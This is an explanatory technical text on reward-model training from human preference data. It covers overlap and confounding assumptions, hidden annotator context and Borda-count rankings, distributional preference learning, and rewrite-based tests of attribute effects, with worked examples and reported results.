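- No confounding. Nothing unrecorded influences both which texts people see and which they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do.
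- Sufficient latent features. Some set of features of the prompt and the responses captures everything that affects the choice. "Latent" means that nobody has to have recorded these features in the data.
- Overlap. Every combination of those features, for the prompt and for both responses, has some chance of appearing.

The fourth assumption could not hold without the third. No dataset contains every possible text, but one might contain every combination of purpose, formatting and accuracy. If all four assumptions hold, we can expect the same choice rate for a new pair as for existing pairs with the same features.

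A reward model can ignore features of the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task, if their effect on the score is additive. In that case, $r(x,y)=f_1(\text{response features})+f_2(\text{prompt features})$, and the second term is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of every margin. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the effect is rarely additive. In their example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so shortening the text can improve a summary but make creative writing worse.

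An interaction, the amount by which an attribute's effect differs between two contexts, does not cancel. Let $d$ be 1 if the first response is a list and the second is prose, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both have the same format. People's margin in the list example is then

$$m = 2d + b\,d\,\ell, \qquad b=-3$$

where $\ell$ is now 1 for letters and 0 for instructions. The interaction is $b$, and a model without it gives lists a bonus of 2 everywhere.

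Now suppose that in every pair of letters in the data, both are written in prose. Then $d=0$ for all of those pairs and $b$ drops out. A reward model with $b=-3$ and one with $b=+10$ fit the data equally well, although the second has a margin of +12 for bulleted condolence letters. Adding pairs in which both letters have bullets would not help, because $d=0$ there too. Overlap requires pairs of letters that differ in formatting, and these are rare because language models seldom write bulleted condolence letters. A trained network will still assign a margin to such a pair, and that margin may well be the bonus it learned from instructions.

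In most datasets, a given pair of responses appears with only one prompt, so the data never show directly how the preference between them changes with the prompt. Overlap across prompts has to come from similar pairs that appear with other prompts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Data from several environments can sometimes identify preferences under weaker conditions. A developer can also fill a gap in the data with an assumption. For example, if people feel the same way about bullet points in sympathy emails as in condolence letters, comparisons of emails will identify the missing $b$. But the data cannot confirm that assumption while the letters are missing.

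### An experiment with correlated attributes

Combinations are more often rare than completely absent, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much this hurts learning. They used the truthfulness and instruction-following ratings from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses with AI-generated ratings for several qualities. They discarded the original preferences and computed new ones from a weighted sum of the two ratings, with a weight of ¼ on truthfulness and ¾ on instruction-following. They labeled the response with the higher total as preferred and broke ties at random.

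They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs each. The correlation between a response's advantage in truthfulness and its advantage in instruction-following was 0 in the first set and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the others. They trained the reward models on only the texts and the choices. They then tested each model separately on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

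| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar kinds of pair | Accuracy on pairs that break the correlation | Expected share of such pairs in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs stays near 68%, while accuracy on the pairs that break the correlation falls from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see almost nothing wrong. The last column comes from a formula in the paper, $\tfrac12-\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is exact if the rating differences are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. When one response rates higher on both qualities, almost any weighting of them predicts the right winner, so only the remaining pairs show how much each quality matters.

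The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to the value in the third row, so ordinary preference data can fall well within the range where this matters.

The correlation explains only part of the gap between the two tests. The gap is 4.8 points with no correlation in training and 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9. Pairs that break the correlation are harder regardless of training, because the two qualities partly offset each other and the totals are closer. The preferences are identifiable in all of these training sets, since no combination is entirely missing and unlimited data would determine the weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the drop a statistical problem caused by a near-violation of overlap.

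The reward models were also small networks on top of a frozen language model, and they correctly predicted only about two thirds of choices that followed a fixed rule. A large reward model with more data might lose less accuracy. The rule was the same for every prompt, so the experiment didn't directly test conditional preferences. But estimating an interaction also requires enough pairs in which formatting and purpose don't go together as they usually do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a second experiment in which annotators' objectives were correlated with the type of prompt, and accuracy again fell on the combinations that were rare in training.

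### Checks to run before training

The simplest check is to count, for each context, the pairs whose two responses differ in the attribute of interest. Counting responses is misleading because many pairs may not differ in that attribute. If one condolence letter in ten has bullets and a dataset has 1,000 pairs of letters, about 810 pairs compare prose with prose, 10 compare lists with lists, and only 180 give direct evidence about formatting by comparing a list with prose. If people choose the list 27% of the time, those 180 pairs estimate the margin of −1 with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{180 \times 0.27 \times 0.73}$, or about 0.17. A tenth of the data would contain 18 such pairs and give a standard error of 0.53, which barely separates the margin from zero. A reward model can't be expected to learn the reversal from so few pairs without help from other data.

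A developer also needs to check whether attributes vary together. If the bulleted letters are nearly always the longer ones, the data contain little evidence about the effect of bullets separate from length. The developer can calculate how the two responses in each pair differ in attributes such as length, formatting and accuracy, then compute the correlations between these differences within each context and count the pairs in which the differences in two attributes have opposite signs. A logistic regression of the choices on these differences, with an interaction term for each context, brings this information together. A large standard error on an interaction means that the data provide little information about it. The regression covers only labeled attributes.

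Pukdee and colleagues offer a check that needs no list of attributes. Their connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q[f-g]}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two score functions the reward model could learn, $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ are their margins on the training pairs, and the denominator is how much the functions differ, within prompts, on the responses that matter in use. If two functions agree on all the training pairs and disagree in use, $\lambda$ is zero. The functions with $b=-3$ and $b=+10$ are such a pair.

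To try a version of it on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback prompts, with a strong reward model supplying the right answers:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
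| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused datasets have low connectivity to these general prompts and give the lowest accuracy, despite wide margins. But there are only four datasets, and connectivity ranks the two with the lowest accuracy in the wrong order. Connectivity looks useful for spotting a dataset badly matched to its purpose, but hardly useful for choosing between two reasonable ones.

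The remaining checks require some new annotation. Having twenty or thirty people judge the same pairs gives actual choice rates. Without these, the estimated size of a preference depends on the network's smoothness. Xing's loop test requires all three pairwise comparisons within sets of three responses to the same prompt. The sum of log-odds around a loop will almost never be exactly zero in a finite sample, so the developer should compare it with sums from choices simulated using the fitted scores, as Xing did.

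Recording how long each choice takes may help distinguish indifference from inattention. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgments in which people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds, when the bars were equally close, to 1.4 seconds, when the difference was largest, so it provided information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. This result may not carry over to judging letters of condolence, where a quick choice could also mean that the annotator didn't read to the end.

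## When annotators judge by purposes the data do not record

Counting pairs by context works only if the prompt shows what the context is. Given "Write up these notes for Sam", one annotator may assume that Sam has to reset a router, and another that Sam's mother has died. The same annotator may also make different assumptions on different days. These assumptions can lead to different choices between the same list and the same paragraph, but the dataset records only the texts and the choices.

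*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive. This includes the annotator's identity, the criteria in their instructions and the purpose they assumed. It also includes random slips of judgment, so finding hidden context does not show that anyone judged by a different purpose.

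Disagreement itself is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets in which three to five people judged each pair. Leaving aside ties and slight leanings, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair:

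| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These are the researchers' guesses about other people's reasons. But many of the formatting disputes were about when lists and headings are appropriate, which is where a conditional preference would show up. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trains on it loses some of this evidence.

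### Why training ranks responses by Borda count

Take one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$, averaged over all the hidden contexts. The usual training loss is then proportional to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

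$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$ if $a$ is compared once with each rival. The right side is the actual number of wins, known as the Borda count after a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

The scores must put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. If $a$ had the higher Borda count but $r(a) \le r(b)$, the reward model would give $a$ no better chance than $b$ of beating any third response, and at most an even chance of beating $b$. The predicted wins of $a$ could then not exceed those of $b$, which contradicts the equation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists and doesn't affect the argument. Xing's misranked options, described earlier,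 follow the same rule.

Suppose the prompt about Sam has three responses: a numbered list (A), a short paragraph (B) and a long formal letter (C). The 60% of annotators who assume the prompt asks for instructions rank them A, B, C. The 40% who assume it asks for a letter of condolence rank them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, list | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
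| B, paragraph | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C, formal letter | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Its best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, so it predicts that only 42% of annotators will choose A over B.

If C is removed, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and the fitted margin of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of A correctly predicts that rate. The annotators' preferences between A and B have not changed. C affected the result because everyone ranks B above C, while 40% rank C above A. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled, as well as on how often annotators compare each pair.

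Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their rankings. If the 60% claimed to rank the formal letter above the paragraph, the counts would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

B may be the right winner. The people who want instructions may only slightly prefer the list, while a bulleted letter of condolence could be hurtful. If so, B has the higher expected utility, the standard that Pitis and colleagues use for ambiguous prompts. If the strengths of these preferences are reversed, A has the higher expected utility.

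Choices cannot settle this without an assumption about noise, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with two responses. The first is worth 0 to everybody. In one case, the second is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the rest. In the other case, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. If people always choose the response worth more to them, the vote is 50–50 in both cases, but the second response's average value is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Any method that uses only the choices must therefore get one of the cases wrong.

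The paper's more realistic example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions, whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the reward model gives that information a lower score, even though a minority badly needs it. Giving strong preferences more weight would fix this case, but it could also let a small group with extreme views control the results.

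Hidden context does no such harm when it acts as ordinary noise. If it adds an independent random amount to each response's value, drawn from the same reasonably shaped distribution, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. An assumed purpose isn't noise of this kind, because it raises the value of the list while lowering the value of the paragraph.

The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) derives the same Borda ranking for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

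### Learning a distribution of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a distribution. The distribution is meant to show how a response's value varies with whatever the data leave out. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

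where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons. A response whose value varies a lot will sometimes lose to weak rivals and beat strong ones, so its win rates stay closer to 50%, and the reward model can fit them by widening its distribution.

To summarise a whole dataset, they compute

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

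which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. A lower value suggests more hidden context.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in the other. Even when the two parts were pooled, a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 judge a random half of the pairs again by the opposite criterion.

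| Version | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both, criterion hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ten fixed scores | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions $r^2$ is lowest for the mixed data, so the method detected the hidden criterion. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 corresponds to mixed criteria in one row and a single criterion in the other. A tester therefore can't interpret one $r^2$ alone and needs to compare it with the $r^2$ for comparable data with a known purpose, scored by the same version.

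Distributions also make it possible to rank replies cautiously. The researchers took prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training and checked how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data did so for 25% of the prompts. For the version with ten fixed scores, ranking replies by the mean gave 32%, but ranking them by the lowest percentile of the distribution gave only 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, two points below the ordinary model's. For the notes for Sam, cautious ranking would favour a response that is acceptable for every purpose, probably the short paragraph, which is a sensible choice under uncertainty but not a conditional preference.

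A wide distribution shows that the data are missing something, but not what. It could be a second purpose, a difference in taste or carelessness. The formula also treats the values of the two responses as independent, so it cannot represent the fact that the list is good exactly when the paragraph is poor. The 50–50 example applies equally to these models and to ordinary ones, because both are trained on the same choices.

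Even so, detecting pairs that divide annotators is useful, because ordinary reward models do it badly. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs that didn't, even after training on every individual label. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong public reward model at the time, gave its preferred response an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed, and 76% on pairs that most annotators had called ties. Their own distributional model distinguished divisive pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

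### When the purpose also shapes the prompt

In much preference data, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt. Their purpose affects both what they ask and which response they choose, which violates the no-confounding assumption described earlier. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabelled HH-RLHF data to measure how harmful this is. GPT-3.5 had supplied the missing judgments, so they had labels by both criteria for both types of prompt.

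They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. What varied was how often the criterion matched the type of prompt, from 50% of pairs (no relation) to 100% (as in the original data). They told every reward model which criterion applied, so the purpose was no longer hidden. They did not reveal the type of prompt. All three designs started from embeddings, the numerical summaries of a text that a language model computes:

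- The base model adds the criterion to the embedding and passes both through one network.
- The multihead model turns the embedding into a set of features that both criteria share, then scores them with a separate output network for each criterion.
- The adversarial model is a multihead model with an extra network that tries to guess the criterion from the shared features. Training rewards the features for defeating the guess, which should strip out information about the type of prompt.

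The test used new pairs, some with the usual combination of criterion and prompt and others with the reverse, such as replies to a harmful request judged by their helpfulness.

| Matches in training | Base, mismatched test | Multihead, mismatched test | Adversarial, mismatched test | Adversarial, matched test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
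| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When criterion and prompt type coincided completely, all three designs scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on matched cases did not reveal this problem, and the adversarial model's was at its highest. So recording the purpose is not enough if each purpose comes with its own kind of prompt, and a better architecture cannot make up for judgments that were never collected. But once a tenth of the training pairs were mismatched, the adversarial model gained more than five points on mismatched cases, while the base model gained one.

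Part of the drop may instead come from a change of labeller. The matched labels came from people and the mismatched ones from GPT-3.5, which agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion. At 100%, the reward models were therefore tested on a new labeller as well as a new combination. This doesn't affect the comparison between designs, since all three were given the same test.

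### Models that learn how raters differ

If the hidden context is the person, a developer can reveal some of it by keeping an anonymous ID for each rater. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give rater $h$ the score

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_i w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

All raters share the features $\phi_i$, which a network learns from everyone's comparisons, but each has their own weights $w_{h,i}$. If a feature tracked list formatting, a rater who likes lists would have a positive weight on it. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights with a small logistic regression.

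To test this, they invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve its predictions. Training on pooled choices had apparently discarded the features that distinguish one rater from another, so a developer may be unable to add personal preferences afterwards.

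Simulated raters are more consistent than people. In another test, other reward models served as raters, and the approach matched or beat the ordinary baselines in most cases after the researchers removed the pairs on which those models mostly agreed. In both settings, a rater's weights stay the same from one judgment to the next. The model can learn that one person likes lists more than another does and, through the features, that lists suit some prompts, but it cannot learn that the same person read the same prompt as a request for instructions one day and for a letter on another.

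Another approach gives the reward model information about the person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. For each query, one answer drew on stored facts about the user and the other did not. A model that used those facts and learned from other participants' choices predicted 72.8% of clear preferences. Existing reward models given the same facts averaged 58.8%.

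### Telling noise from hidden context

Suppose that 58% of annotators choose the list for Sam. All three of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with their earlier choice | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone picks the list at random 58% of the time | 49% | 49% | 0 |
| 60% favour the list and 40% the paragraph, and each slips 10% of the time | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
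| 58% always pick the list and 42% always the paragraph | 49% | 0% | 49 points |

A developer can distinguish these explanations by asking the same annotator again, but not by collecting anonymous single choices, however many there are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the gap in the last column equals $\tau/2$, where $\tau$ is the variance between annotators in their average choice, counting the list as +1 and the paragraph as −1. If the gap is zero, stable differences between annotators do not contribute to the disagreement.

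A forced choice can also hide indifference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices have no underlying preference. Repeating a comparison cannot distinguish indifferent people from careless ones, since both choose more or less at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that offering a "no preference" option can distinguish them, though a tester still has to find out whether someone who picks it is indifferent or found the prompt unclear.

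Annotators sometimes change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier judgments. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If every pair were equally clear, people who chose their usual side 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Even a reward model that always predicted each person's usual choice would then be wrong about one judgment in five. The sample is small, and each person judged answers to their own queries, so there is no second annotator to compare with when computing the gap.

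The gap also doesn't capture changes in the purposes one annotator assumes from day to day, which count as noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) raises the related possibility that stress or distress during the work alters what annotators favour. Shifts in random directions would mostly average out, but if working conditions pushed many judgments the same way, the reward model would learn the shift. The paper proposes an audit but does not measure the effect.

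The tester has to ask annotators about purpose to detect when it changes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting short reasons along with choices. A reason given afterwards may be a rationalisation, so it is safer to ask annotators what they think the prompt is for before they see the responses, and to ask for the reason after the choice. The tester can then compare annotators who named the same purpose. In the table's middle case, if everyone who favours the list had said "instructions" and everyone else "a letter", two annotators with the same answer would disagree 18% of the time, as often as one annotator disagrees with themselves. Purpose would then explain all of the stable disagreement. If the figure stayed well above 18%, something else, such as taste, would also be contributing to the disagreement.

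A workable test might use 400 pairs from one kind of prompt. One annotator judges each pair twice, at least several days apart, and a second annotator judges it once. Swapping the positions of the two responses for the repeat keeps a habit of choosing the left-hand one from being mistaken for a stable preference. With 400 pairs, a gap of about 30 points between how often the first annotator agrees with themselves and how often the two annotators agree would have a standard error of roughly three points. If annotators remember their earlier answers, they will look more consistent than they are and the gap will be too wide.

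Collecting repeat judgments leaves less of the budget for other uses. Barreto and colleagues show that a few comparisons from each of many raters are better for predicting new users' choices than many comparisons from each of a few raters. It therefore makes sense to collect repeats and reasons on a small subset, and single judgments from as many people as possible on the rest.

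## Making pairs of responses that differ in one attribute

Annotators' choices show what a reward model could have learned. A tester can find out what it did learn by changing one attribute of a response and seeing how the score changes. Pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute rarely occur naturally, so someone has to make them.

### Why averages over existing responses mislead

An easier method needs no new text. The tester labels every response in a dataset as a list or prose, then subtracts the average score of the prose from the average score of the lists. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call this the naive method in *RATE* and point out that it can give a large estimated effect for an attribute that the reward model ignores.

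Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for accuracy and none for using a list, and that 80% of the list responses in a dataset are accurate but only 50% of the prose responses are. Lists then average 2.4 points and prose 1.5, so comparing the averages gives an estimated effect of +0.9 for lists, when the true effect is zero. Collecting more responses of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around 0.9 but would not bring the estimate closer to zero.

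The naive method also compares responses to different prompts, so the part of the score that depends only on the prompt does not cancel out. Suppose 90% of the lists and 20% of the prose responses answer requests for instructions, and the rest answer requests for letters. If the reward model scores responses to requests for instructions 2 points higher, whatever their format, this adds $(0.9 - 0.2) \times 2 = 1.4$ points to the naive estimate for lists.

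### Phrases, human editors and language models

The simplest way to make a pair is to add a fixed phrase. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) appended the word "Confidence" and a number to each response. Some comparisons used the same response twice, once with a high number and once with a low one. The reward models tended to favour the version with the high number, and only the number can explain this because the two versions were otherwise identical.

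Comparing a response that has an added phrase with one that has none is riskier. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with a phrase expressing certainty and −1.86 for statements with a phrase expressing doubt. Part of the 5.89 drop from plain to doubtful statements may be a penalty for the extra words, since scores also drop by 3.21 when the phrase expresses certainty. The difference between the two phrases, 2.68, is a better estimate of the effect of doubt.

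Phrases are easy to add in many contexts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used five reward models to compare answers with and without added expressions of uncertainty. For one model, adding uncertainty raised the score of a wrong answer on 6% of school maths questions and 63% of questions in the Plausible QA dataset. The two sets of questions differ in many ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but averaging the two results would hide it.

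Few attributes depend on a single phrase. A script can turn prose into a list by putting each sentence on its own line after a bullet, but no simple script can make an answer more cheerful or less complex. Human editors can do this well. *CREST* (2023) compares hand-made and machine-made edits meant to reverse a text's label, such as turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. The hand-made edits usually succeeded, and on film reviews the paper's own program did about as well.

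*CREST* also found that the more of a text the program could replace, the more often the edit worked and the less the result resembled the original. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found the same trade-off when it asked language models to alter an input so that their own prediction would change. On a dataset about income, they succeeded 97% of the time with no limit on the alteration and 36% when told to make the smallest one. That task is quite different from rewriting a letter, but a tester who insists on tiny edits may likewise get pairs in which the attribute has hardly changed.

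Language models can now rewrite text cheaply enough for large tests. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They told it to change one attribute, for example by making the response longer or more negative, and to leave everything else the same. GPT-4o usually changed the attribute, but it also corrected typos and tidied formatting, and it sometimes answered questions it was supposed to rewrite.

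### Rewriting twice

Rewrites have side effects, so the method in *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) is designed to put the same side effects on both sides of the comparison. In one test case, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. In the reviews that start with a vowel, the researchers had added typos to 30% of the words.

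| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some" | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some" | yes | −5.6 |

In the first rewrite, GPT-4o removed the opening vowel but also corrected the typos, so the difference in reward between the original and this rewrite, $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$, could come from either change. The second rewrite restores the vowel and keeps the corrections, so comparing the two rewrites gives the effect of the vowel alone, $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$.

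In general, let $y'$ be the first rewrite of a response $y$, which reverses the attribute, and $y''$ the second, which changes it back. The estimated effect for that response is always the score with the attribute minus the score without it:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(x,y'')-r(x,y') & \text{if } y \text{ had the attribute}\\ r(x,y')-r(x,y'') & \text{if } y \text{ lacked it}\end{cases}$$

The original's own score does not enter into the calculation.

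Averaging $\delta$ over all responses estimates the attribute's average effect, or average treatment effect. Averaging over only the responses that had the attribute gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging over the others gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). Reber and colleagues found that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially.

Conditional preferences are one reason why they differ. Suppose a reward model has learned people's margins from the earlier example, +2 for lists in instructions and −1 in letters, and that 90% of the lists and 20% of the prose answer requests for instructions. Then the effects are

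$$\text{ATT} = 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7, \qquad \text{ATU} = 0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.4$$

If a quarter of the responses are lists, the average effect is $0.25 \times 1.7 + 0.75 \times (-0.4)$, or about +0.1. For a developer who worries that training will add lists to responses that now lack them, the −0.4 for those responses is more relevant than the average.

### When the errors cancel

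Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. Let $w$ be the attribute, $z$ everything that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and $\xi$ everything it might change by accident (such as typos).

The first assumption is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Each rewrite draws a new $\xi$ from the same distribution, whether it adds the attribute or removes it. The second is that the score is a sum:

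$$r = A(x,w,z) + B(x,\xi)$$

Both rewrites then have the same expected $B$, which cancels, and what remains is $A(x,1,z)-A(x,0,z)$, the effect of the attribute.

Because $A$ depends on the prompt $x$, the attribute's effect can be positive for instructions and negative for letters, so the method can measure conditional preferences. $B$ also depends on $x$, so typos may lower the reward more in a job application than in a chat. The second assumption rules out an interaction between the accidental changes and the attribute. If typos lower the reward more in lists than in prose, and GPT-4o corrects them all, the method measures the effect of lists in text without typos, which may differ from their effect in the original responses.

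The paper's sample rewrites include one case where rewriting twice helps and one where it can't. In the first, the original response asks what the user means by "task rabbit". Told to make it positive, GPT-4o explained the service instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The negative rewrite of that explanation scored 0.094. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.031 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but 0.014 when the two rewrites are compared, because both explain the service.

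In the second case, the original response lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the text positive again. The estimated effect of positive sentiment from the double rewrite is therefore 0.070, but the negative version is also false. Rewriting introduces this falsehood in only one direction, which violates the first assumption, and a second rewrite doesn't remove it from the comparison.

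Errors that build up over successive rewrites are a subtler problem. Suppose every rewrite makes the text slightly more formal, which adds 0.1 to the score. For responses that had the attribute, the version with it has been rewritten twice and the version without it once, so the estimate is 0.1 too high. For responses that lacked the attribute, the estimate is 0.1 too low. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, these errors cancel in the average effect but add 0.2 to the difference between the ATT and the ATU. A tester can detect this by rewriting a sample a third time. The first and third rewrites have the same value of the attribute, so their average scores should match. Here they would differ by 0.2.

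### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, Reber and colleagues took real texts and created artificial correlations in them, in three experiments:

- The first used the film reviews with typos. As the researchers raised the share of misspelled words in reviews that start with a vowel, both the naive and the single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, the expected answer.
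- In the second, a small sentiment classifier took the place of the reward model, since its output should not depend on length. The researchers chose about 9,000 reviews so that the share of long reviews among the positive ones rose in steps from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not move.
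- The third measured the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model, ArmoRM, while the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased. The true effect is unknown, but it should stay constant. The naive estimate rose, and both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, the double rewrite more so.

The second rewrite therefore matters most when the rewriter corrects something correlated with the attribute in the data, as in the first experiment. Otherwise, a single rewrite removes most of the error.

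On leading reward models, the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite ones, and those for sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with one that the company NCSOFT designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including length. The improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. The same method can compare reward models with people, as the next section describes.

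The result is good evidence that naive estimates overstate the effect of length. The size of the true effect is less certain, because it is hard to define a change that affects only length.

### Attributes that do not change alone

Making a response longer means adding content, so the measured effect of length is the effect of whatever the rewriter chose to add. The addition can improve the response if it is useful information or worsen it if it is repetition. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, and that the rise flattens beyond about 100 tokens (word fragments). It also cites evidence that language models write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications.

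*RATE* includes a sample response about solid-state drives that lists "Smaller form factors available" among their advantages. GPT-4o rewrote the response to be longer, explaining what this means, and then rewrote the longer version to be short again. The original scored 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the second rewrite 0.163. The reported effect of length is 0.040 when the longer version is compared with the original, and 0.010 when it is compared with the second rewrite. Some of this gap is a legitimate correction, since GPT-4o had also tidied the formatting. But the second rewrite kept some of the added content, still saying that the drives suit compact devices, so the two rewrites may differ less than a natural short answer and a natural long one. If this is common, the method understates the effect of length.

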